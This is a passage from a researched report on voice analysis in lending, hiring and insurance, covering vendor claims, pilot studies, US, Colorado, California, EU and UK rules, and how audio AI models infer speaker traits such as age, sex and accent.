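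The comparison of true and false answers is closer to what a lender needs, but they may have been answers to different questions. A borrower might lie about other debts and tell the truth about an employer's name, and questions about debt could make anyone tense. Lee also knew which answers were false and left out parts of the calls that the loan consultant considered meaningless. A lender would have to judge the whole call without knowing which answers were false.

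The paper reports no accuracy figure and no test on new borrowers. Its main results are a few graphs, and the text doesn't make clear whether suspicious voices vary more or less in pitch than honest ones. The sound quality may also have added errors. Lee filtered out frequencies below 300 Hz, which is above the usual pitch of an adult's speaking voice, though software can still infer that pitch from the overtones. The study is at most a reason to do a proper test. Lee suggested using deep learning in future research and accepted that judging all credit by voice would be a problem.

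### What inventors and vendors claim

*Credit risk decision management system and method using voice analytics*, a patent by Gopinathan, Kuma and colleagues, describes a system that would extract measurements from a customer's voice and feed them to a predictive model. The model would estimate the probability of default, the customer's intent to pay and the risk of fraud. A second analysis could use a transcript of the call. The inventors write in the abstract that emotions during loan calls "are shown to have high correlation with specific loan outcomes", but they give no figures there. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new and not obvious, but they don't test whether it predicts defaults, so the patent isn't evidence that the system does so or that any lender has used it.

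Voicesense, an Israeli company, has sold software that analyzes intonation, pace and stress instead of the content of speech, according to Speech Technology's *Progress Made Toward Speech Based Predictive Analytics*. The same trade magazine reported in *VoiceSense Launches SEAL, a Speech-Based Predictive Analytics Tool* that the software had accurately predicted loan defaults from recorded calls in pilots with several banks and insurers. Slashdot's product listing, *Voicesense Description*, advertises a "Loan Default Predictor" that needs only a minute of conversation.

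Because the tester already knows who repaid, old recordings are a reasonable way to test such software, as long as the company didn't also use them to build the model. No independent study of Voicesense's default predictions appears to be public. As of May 2019, the company said it was "in discussions" with banks about using the technology (Catlin, 2019, *Could Your Voice Pass A Credit Check?*). This is compatible with the reports of pilots, but it isn't evidence that any bank had adopted the product.

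Catlin, writing for a company that sells credit reports, argues that ordinary credit scores work well because they rely on how people have handled earlier debts, which is hard to fake. Voice would probably be easier to fake, because applicants who learned that long pauses lowered their scores could rehearse their answers. The people most likely to rehearse might include those who plan not to repay.

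Other marketing is even harder to check. *How Is AI Transforming Credit Risk Assessment in Modern Banking?*, a blog post from a seller of voice software, describes an unnamed "major European bank" that linked pauses and changes in tone to later repayment problems. It also cites a study in which voice analytics improved the accuracy of default prediction by 23%. Without the original figures, a lender can't tell how large that improvement was. If accuracy started at 70%, it could have risen to 86%, or errors could have fallen by 23%, which would put accuracy at about 77%.

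Clearspeed, whose yes-or-no questions insurers use, also markets its screening to lenders. In *Loan and credit processing*, it offers to find applicants who conceal or misrepresent information. This differs from predicting default, because an honest borrower may lose a job and stop paying, and someone who exaggerated their income may repay in full.

*Are Managerial Vocal Cues Relevant to Debt Markets?* used software to analyze executives' voices on earnings calls and compared the results with the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a company's failure to pay its debts. When executives sounded more positive, the price of this insurance tended to rise, which the researchers relate to risk-taking. A lender that rewarded applicants for sounding upbeat could therefore be making a mistake. However, the study is weak evidence about consumers, because it measured how markets priced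 large companies' debts rather than whether borrowers repaid their loans.

Voice analysis is far better documented in hiring, where HireVue's critics could examine published audits, pass rates and error rates. No public audit of a voice score used in lending appears to exist, and no outsider appears to have tested one by submitting altered recordings. Nobody has publicly documented a bank that routinely refuses loans because of applicants' voices.

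### Lendsqr's pilot in Nigeria

The clearest documented trial is by Lendsqr, a Nigerian company that makes software for lenders. In 2025 it was using its own money to test a model that predicts repayment from recordings of borrowers. Instead of filling out a form, applicants talk to the model, answering questions about their jobs and repayment plans by voice or video, according to TechCabal's *Lendsqr develops AI to assess Nigerian borrowers by face and voice*. The loans are meant to be 30,000 to 50,000 naira (about $18 to $31).

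The software looks for signals such as tone, confidence and coherence, which give the lender extra information when ordinary records are missing, Folake Balogun reported in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. Adedeji Olowe, the chief executive, said it isn't a lie detector. A government ministry and Google partly funded the project.

Lendsqr says the model is 76% accurate and plans to release it when it reaches 90%, TechCabal reports. Overall accuracy can mislead here, as it did in the Oklahoma jail study, because most borrowers may repay. In an example Olowe gave, 9,000 of a lender's 10,000 borrowers repay thanks to better screening. A program that predicted repayment for all 10,000 would reach Lendsqr's 90% target without analyzing any voices.

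The 76% would be more impressive if Lendsqr had tested the model on equal numbers of people who did and didn't repay. Suppose the model classifies 76% of each group correctly, and 2,000 of 10,000 applicants would default. If the lender approved only the applicants the model predicted would repay, the default rate would fall from 20% to about 7%, but the lender would also turn away 1,920 of the 8,000 people who would have repaid. Lendsqr doesn't appear to have said how it calculated the 76%.

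It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the voice or the face. A borrower who says she sells phone credit every day and will repay after Friday's market gives the lender useful information, but a typed answer would contain it too. In Zhang and colleagues' interview study, adding voice and face to the transcript improved predictions very little. Their model predicted human ratings, not repayment, so Lendsqr could get a different result. To find out, it would have to compare predictions from the transcript alone with predictions from the full recording.

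Lendsqr promised to publish its findings before the end of September 2025 and to let competitors use the data. More than a year later, no published results can be found. The project may have failed or been delayed. The 76% figure is still only the company's description of an early result.

### Would voice scores widen access to credit?

TechCabal reports that only 6% of Nigerian adults have had formal credit. Olowe's examples of people lenders overlook are a kiosk trader and a *danfo* (minibus) driver who deal entirely in cash. They may be very reliable, but they have no payslips or bank statements to prove it. IFC's *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), from the World Bank's private-sector arm, estimates that 3 billion people lack an adequate credit history and 1.3 billion lack a bank account.

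Even a crude voice score could help people whom every lender refuses. If it approves half of the reliable traders who apply, those traders are better off and the other half are no worse off. This argument is strongest when the lender has no other information. It is weaker if lenders start using the score on people who already qualify for loans, because some of them could lose access to credit.

Lenders can also use other new data sources instead of voice, including the mobile money transactions, digital payments and business records that IFC discusses. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials*, studied loans from a large Indian online lender and found that data from borrowers' phones predicted defaults better than their credit scores did. Call logs improved the predictions further. Abuya (2026), in *Next Wave*, describes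 lenders returning to people whose incomes they understand and whose cash flows they can see. Such records also raise privacy problems, but a record of regular sales is obviously connected to the ability to repay. They are less useful for Olowe's cash-only trader, who may have hardly any such records.

The main objection is that a voice score may measure something other than what it is meant to. Voices usually reveal a speaker's sex, and Lee notes that they also carry regional speech habits and signs of health. Suppose a drought in one region caused many farmers to default on loans in the training data. A model could learn to associate their accent with default, and then give a lower score to a shopkeeper who grew up there but now lives in a city. Where accents differ between ethnic groups, the model could discriminate by ethnicity in the same way. Breathlessness from an illness, or nervousness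 about applying for a first loan, could also lower someone's score for "confidence".

These risks are greatest for the people voice scoring is supposed to help, who may have had less schooling or have to answer in a second language. Lendsqr also plans to test its model in Canada on immigrants and new students, whose accents could differ from those in its Nigerian training data. *AI adoptions widen financial access for MSMEs, individuals* (Olawoyin and Idowu, 2026) reports a lender's warning that AI may not bring real financial inclusion unless the data cover women, informal workers, smallholder farmers and small businesses.

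A lender could settle much of this by recording everyone's interview and then lending to a random sample regardless of their voice scores. Lenders normally never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Agarwal and colleagues estimated those outcomes with machine learning but did not observe them. With loans as small as Lendsqr's, observing them would be fairly cheap. A thousand loans of $18 come to $18,000, and if 30% of the borrowers repaid nothing, the lender would lose $5,400 plus its costs.

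The lender could then compare a model that used the applicants' answers and any financial records with one that also used their voices. If the voice didn't improve predictions for later applicants, there would be no reason to collect it. If it did, the lender should check whether the improvement remained among people of the same sex, region and first language. It should also count how many people in each group would have repaid but got a low score. Overall accuracy could hide a large difference between groups, such as low scores for 10% of the men who would have repaid and 30% of the women.

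Ignoring sex may not be the best solution. In a project described by USAID (2024), the US aid agency, researchers used data from a delivery app to build separate credit models for women and men, since different things might predict repayment in each group. They then compared the loan decisions with those of a single model for everyone. A similar comparison for voice could show whether a single model was treating a normal difference between men's and women's voices as a difference in reliability.

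### Giving reasons for a refusal in the United States

An American lender that used such a score would have to explain its refusals. This requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law that bans discrimination in lending. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to get them, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A passage quoted in *Reg B adverse action* adds that the lender can't simply say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

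The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and it can't leave out any of the principal ones. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed. Here is how that might work with invented numbers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 18 | 20 | 2 |
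| Length of pauses | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Variation in pitch | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The lender would have to give "length of pauses" as a reason, and probably "variation in pitch" as well. The reasons on the CFPB's sample notice include "insufficient bank references" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". An applicant can check those for mistakes or try to improve them. It is much harder to dispute the length of a pause, or to know whether shorter pauses would help.

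Even so, the rule may not forbid such a reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and the CFPB requires it to disclose the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the link to creditworthiness isn't clear. A lender that used a few simple voice measurements could therefore probably write a compliant notice, though it might be reluctant to show customers those reasons.

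A refusal is harder to explain if the model uses a voice embedding, which might consist of 192 numbers with no individual meaning. The same method might identify number 87 as the main reason. The lender couldn't substitute "insufficient credit experience" just because it was the nearest item on the form. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checking the "closest identifiable factor" isn't enough if the lender didn't use that factor. "Lack of confidence" would have a similar problem, because it is someone's interpretation of the numbers rather than a factor in the score. Software can estimate which audible qualities influenced a model, but the lender would need to show that the estimate was accurate for that applicant.

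This duty was still in the regulations in late August 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance about it. In a 2022 circular, the agency had confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, must still give reasons (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). It withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023 on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the regulation it explains, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

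Protection against hidden stand-ins for sex or ethnicity has changed more. A CFPB rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending policy that hurt a protected group without a legitimate business justification could be unlawful even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. A voice model could easily mark down women for their pitch without anyone intending it. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing claims based on discriminatory effect, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

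Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation of the law. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists the three changes they are challenging, which don't include the duty to give reasons. If the rule survives, a woman refused a loan because of the pitch of her voice could still learn the reason from the lender's notice, but she would find it harder to challenge the policy unless she could show that the lender meant to discriminate.

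## Laws written for automated assessment

Courts and lawyers have had to work out how Regulation B, BIPA and the Massachusetts lie detector ban apply to voice scores, because none of them was written with such scores in mind. Since 2019, legislators have also passed laws specifically for automated assessment. Some require employers to tell applicants about the software and get their consent, some require audits, some impose duties on companies that use risky systems, and one bans a use outright.

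### Notice and consent in Illinois and Maryland

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020. It applies when an employer asks candidates for jobs in Illinois to record video interviews and uses AI to analyze them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0260* requires the employer to do three things before it asks for the video:

- tell the applicant that AI may analyze the interview;
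- explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses;
- get the applicant's consent.

The employer can share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell anyone else who has a copy to do the same.

An applicant who learns in advance that software will score pauses can at least ask for an accommodation. But the act doesn't define artificial intelligence or say how detailed the explanation must be, so a sentence or two might be enough. If an applicant refuses, the employer may not run the software on their video, but the act doesn't require the employer to consider them in some other way. The act as passed contains no penalty and names no agency to enforce it, which helps explain why applicants sued HireVue under BIPA instead. Since 2022,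 an amendment has required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they rely solely on AI to choose who gets an in-person interview.

Maryland's law is narrower. Since October 1, 2020, employers there have needed an applicant's consent to use facial recognition to create a "facial template" during an interview, according to Law and the Workplace's *Maryland Employers Get Ready for a Host of New Employment Laws* (2020). The applicant consents by signing a waiver. According to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Labor and Employment § 3-717* (2025), the waiver must include the applicant's name, the interview date, a statement of consent, and whether the applicant read the waiver. The waiver doesn't have to state how the employer will use the template.

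The statute covers facial analysis only if its purpose is to recognize or track people, according to Justia's *2020 Maryland Statutes* (2020). A company that scored smiles could argue that it was doing neither, much as HireVue distinguished "expression recognition" from facial recognition. The law doesn't mention voices.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, under which DCI audited HireVue's scores, took effect in July 2023. Employers must publish a yearly independent audit and notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026). Fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows an adverse impact ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool. Such a result could still help an applicant who sued for discrimination.

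For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and the rest have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a scoring tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with the résumé doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that is ignoring the law.

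The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and that staff correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline.

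Two complaints are poor evidence that applicants were satisfied. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and applicants often don't know a tool is screening them. A system that relies on complaints will miss the employers that disclose least. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their post appeared on the blog of DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

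Even with better enforcement, the audits would report only pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. *Null Compliance* calls them disparate impact studies instead of using the law's term, "bias audit", because they measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed a more ambitious law, which would have required companies that make or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. It never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops both the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin,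 *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

What remains is mostly a law about notice and appeal. It will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and several other services. For a rejected job applicant, it would work like this:

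1. Before using the software, the employer gives notice, which can be a prominent public posting.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the employer describes in plain language what part the software played.
3. The applicant can ask which product it was, who made it and what types of personal data it used.
4. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data and ask a person to reconsider the decision.

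The reviewer must be trained to do the review, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the available primary evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. For a recorded interview, that should mean listening to the recording. But the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with 50,000 rejected applicants will probably say that listening to every recording is unreasonable. Applicants might be able to get errors in a transcript fixed, but they have no right to correct a score, such as a low mark for enthusiasm.

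Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general takes action, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The law covers employers, lenders and landlords across the state, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

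The meaning of "materially influences" matters because employers could argue, as in New York, that the recruiter decided and the score was only one input. Under draft rules from October 2026, the software is presumed to have influenced the decision if it produced an output about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

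In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A recruiter who reached the same conclusion as the software for other reasons would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often the more accurate the software was. That description is fair, but the alternative is worse for applicants, who can't know how a recruiter used a score. Mozart Saint Cyr lost his lie detector claim against JPMorgan because he couldn't say specifically why the bank had used HireVue. The draft presumption puts the burden on the employer, which has the records.

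The draft also treats an applicant's final score as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. Crenshaw wants employers to disclose only the categories of data used to produce it, partly because people might use scores to work out how a model operates. Three consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt the final rules by January 1 and has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

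### California's two sets of rules

California's Civil Rights Council has employment regulations, in force since October 2025, that apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems. The regulations state that software that analyzes an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability, and that the employer may need to provide an accommodation. Employers must keep the related records for four years. They don't have to test a tool for bias, but the quality and results of any testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Employers therefore have a reason to test, though the regulations don't specify which groups to include. A careful employer would test the tool on people who stutter as well as on men and women.

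A second set of rules, under California's privacy law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rules apply only to larger companies and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data, and only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company must then let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Hiring software is exempt from this requirement if the employer uses it only to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating.

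The words "works for that purpose" make the exemption depend on the tool's validity, which is rare in these laws. An employer that wants the exemption needs some basis for saying that its tool measures ability. However, it can avoid this requirement if a recruiter who understands the score considers it, along with any other relevant information, before deciding.

### Insurance rules

Colorado's new law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an earlier state law, SB 21-169 of 2021. The 2021 law bans unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other characteristics when insurers use outside consumer data or models based on it. It covers claims as well as pricing. The state adopted detailed rules for life insurers in 2023 and later extended them to car and health insurers.

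Legislators wrote the 2021 law with purchased data in mind, such as credit scores and shopping habits. An insurer that records a claimant and scores the recording could argue that its model uses no outside data. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the detailed rules might not. Insurers will remain subject to SB 26-189 when they hire staff, so in Colorado a job applicant might have clearer rights to an explanation of a voice score than a customer whose claim the insurer rejected.

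The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It has force only in states whose regulator issues it, which about half have done. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written program for managing their AI systems, including those bought from vendors, and lists what examiners may ask to see. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, says an NAIC evaluation tool for examiners has been piloted and is due to roll out nationwide in November. Using the bulletin's list, an examiner could have asked Lemonade for the tests behind its fraud alerts, but the bulletin does not require regulators to publish the answers.

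### The federal retreat

While some states added duties, federal agencies retreated from disparate impact, the doctrine that even unintended discrimination can be unlawful. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. In 2026 the CFPB and the FTC abandoned the doctrine in lending.

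The president can't repeal the disparate-impact doctrine in employment, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they have lost an investigator that could demand a vendor's data at no cost to them. States can fill some of the gap. Illinois now bans the use of AI in hiring when it results in discrimination, "intentional or unintentional", according to J. J. Keller's *AI workplace protections Illinois*. It also requires employers to say when they use AI in hiring.

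### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. It wasn't in the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

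The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. That means data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, including the voice. Unlike the definition in the GDPR, it doesn't require that the data could identify anyone, so HireVue's main argument in the BIPA case wouldn't work here. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives examples of what counts:

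| What the software does | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Counts how often a newsreader smiles | No, it only observes an expression |
| Detects that a driver is tired | No, fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious | Yes |
| Infers emotions from written text | No, text isn't biometric data |
| Infers emotions from how someone types | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines exclude text from the ban, but they aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and a court could decide otherwise. The ban itself refers only to "AI systems to infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the act's definition of emotion recognition, so that the ban and the act's other rules on the subject have the same scope. That is a sensible reading, and under it, software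 that scores only the transcript of an interview is probably outside the ban, even if it judges how enthusiastic the applicant's words are.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace also protects job applicants. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment because the imbalance of power already exists at that stage. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists emotion recognition during recruitment and in admission tests for new students among the banned uses.

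A call center may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff sound angry. It may use the analysis to train them, but only if the results don't reach human resources or affect anyone's prospects. It may also track customers' anger on the same calls, as long as it doesn't track the employees' emotions at the same time, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. The company therefore has to separate the two voices before analyzing the call. Budapest Bank, which Hungary's regulator fined in 2022, had analyzed both voices.

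The Commission says the treatment differs because employers and schools have power over people. An employee can't easily refuse, while a customer can in principle take their business elsewhere. This reasoning makes sense for someone calling about a phone contract, but it is less convincing for someone who needs a loan, or who has had a crash and can claim only from their own insurer. The act also bases the ban on doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and those doubts apply just as much to customers.

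The exceptions are narrow. The Commission's guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so an employer can't analyze voices to prevent theft or fraud. They also exclude general monitoring of stress at work from the medical exception.

### High-risk systems and the new dates

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is still "high-risk" under the act. So is software for recruiting and selecting workers, assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design for human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Companies that use these systems to assess people must tell them so.

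Claims on car or home insurance aren't on the high-risk list, and the entry on credit exempts fraud detection. Voice screening of claimants may still be high-risk as emotion recognition, because the definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions. Clearspeed says it doesn't read emotions, but an insurer that uses its ratings to find people who mean to deceive would struggle to argue that it isn't inferring an intention.

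These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as interview and credit scoring software, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The ban on inferring emotions at work remains in force.

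Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analyzing them is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. A bank that analyzes callers' moods should therefore already be telling them.

The amendments also allow companies that use AI, as well as those that build it, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. HireVue often lacked data on applicants' disabilities, and employers in Europe now have a clearer legal way to collect it.

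### Warnings and audits in Britain

The AI Act doesn't cover Britain, which has no equivalent ban. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organizations against relying on emotion analysis, including software that analyzes voices and faces. Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said the ICO hadn't yet seen any such technology that met the requirements of data protection law. The warning created no new rule, but a company that ignored it would have a harder time claiming later that it didn't know the risk.

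In November 2024 the ICO published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' sex or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of having candidates provide it. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

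Some suppliers guessed candidates' characteristics to check their tools for bias, without the candidates' knowledge. An audit based on wrong guesses can miss a real disparity. The ICO discovered the guessing because it could see how the tools worked, which a table of pass rates would not have shown. However, the companies had agreed to take part, and the report didn't identify which of them had done what, so employers couldn't use it to choose between products.

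### One interview tool under each approach

Suppose a company sells an interview tool that measures pitch, loudness and pauses, turns them into a score for "enthusiasm", and sorts applicants into three tiers. A recruiter sees the tiers and decides whom to call.

| Law | What would have to change | Could employers keep the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview act | Explain the use of tone beforehand and get consent | Yes |
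| Maryland | Nothing, if the tool ignores faces | Yes |
| New York City | Publish a yearly audit and notify candidates, if the score carries enough weight | Yes, whatever the audit finds |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Give notice, explain rejections and offer human review where reasonable | Yes |
| California employment rules | Keep records, accommodate disabled applicants and be ready to defend the results | Yes, unless it discriminates unlawfully |
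| EU AI Act | Stop inferring enthusiasm from voices | No |

Under the Commission's guidelines, companies can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, so renaming the score "positive attitude" wouldn't help the seller. A tool that reported only how fast someone spoke would probably be legal, since it would measure speech without inferring a feeling. From December 2027 it would have to meet the high-risk requirements, including the one on accuracy. But if the seller promised only that the tool would match human raters, it might meet that requirement even if the seller never showed that fast talkers do the job better.

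The seller could also switch to scoring the transcript, as HireVue did. That would take the tool outside the EU's ban but wouldn't help a deaf applicant whose words the software transcribes incorrectly. New York's audit wouldn't count deaf applicants as a group, and Illinois's law would only entitle her to a notice. Colorado's law could help her most, because a reviewer who listened to her answers could notice the errors in the transcript. But she would have to know to ask for a review, and the employer would have to accept that it was commercially reasonable.

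The ban is also the easiest of these laws to enforce. A regulator can often recognize a violation from the seller's own description of the product, without needing pass rates, source code or an applicant who knows what happened. But the ban would also block a tone score that did identify good employees. In hiring that loss looks small, since HireVue itself dropped tone analysis because it added little predictive power.

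## What general-purpose audio models infer about a speaker

The seller of an interview tool can comply with the EU's ban by removing the tool's "enthusiasm" score. A general-purpose audio model, which takes in speech directly and can do many tasks with it, has no such score to remove. If an employer gives it interview recordings and asks whom to hire, the way an applicant sounds could still affect its answer, even if its developer never meant it to assess anyone.

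### From sound to vectors

HireVue's scoring model receives only a transcript, but an audio model takes in the sound itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, describe how such models usually work:

1. Software cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices.
2. A neural network, the audio encoder, turns the slices into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
3. The software turns the user's typed question into vectors of the same length and joins the two sequences.
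4. A language model takes in the combined sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The number of slices, rounding the division down, is

(length of recording − length of slice) / (time between starts) + 1

A ten-second answer contains 998 slices if each lasts 25 milliseconds and they start 10 milliseconds apart. Some models represent audio as tokens from a fixed list of sounds instead of as vectors.

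If a nervous woman from Lagos and a relaxed man from Leeds both say "I would talk to her in private", the transcripts are identical. An audio model would produce different vectors for the two recordings, because pitch, accent and emotion are part of the sound. The model can use those differences even without being asked to.

HireVue could stop scoring pauses by deleting them from its list of inputs, but an audio model has no such list. An employer that wants the model to judge only the words can give it a transcript, although that brings back the transcription errors that hurt deaf applicants. *The Model Hears You* (2025) argues that companies using audio models should consider the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a program should get only the access its task requires.

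A model may also encode information that it barely uses. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the early layers of audio models encoded how people spoke, and the middle layers, which concentrate on content, gradually suppressed this information.

### Three meanings of "by default"

The claim that audio models profile speakers "by default" can mean that a model can infer a trait when asked, that it mentions the trait unasked, or that the trait affects its answer without being mentioned. These need separate tests, because a model that refuses to guess a speaker's sex could still recommend different jobs to men and women.

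VoxSafeBench compared what models could detect in audio with what they mentioned in their answers. In one test, a child's voice asked for help with tasks that call for adult supervision, such as using a power drill. When asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni was right 90% of the time. When responding to the request itself, it took the child's age into account and said so in 0.5% of its answers. The figures were 83% and 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 58% and zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio.

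The models tested often didn't mention a speaker's trait that they could recognize, even when mentioning it would have been useful. They might have mentioned such traits even less if the testers hadn't reminded every model that the right response might depend on who was speaking. A trait that a model didn't mention may still have affected its response.

### How Gifts profiles a speaker

Most of the research tests whether models can infer traits on request. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an eavesdropper could learn from recordings of someone's daily life about twelve attributes: age, sex, accent, health, habits, personality, social preferences, social class, income, occupation, education and marital status.

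The team found that audio models heard well but reasoned badly. Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a Scottish accent, but when the team asked it to explain its reasoning, it called the same speaker American. The team therefore paired an audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a stronger reasoner that worked only with text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their method, Gifts, takes its name from its five steps:

1. **Guidance.** Claude gets a transcript and a description of the sounds, and advises Gemini what to listen for.
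2. **Inference.** Gemini listens to the clip and guesses the attribute.
3. **Forensics.** Claude writes true-or-false questions about clues that would support the guess, and Gemini answers them from the audio.
4. **Scrutinization.** Claude decides whether the guess is reasonable. If it isn't, Gemini makes a second guess and Claude picks the better one.
5. **Consolidation.** Claude combines the results from all the clips of the same person.

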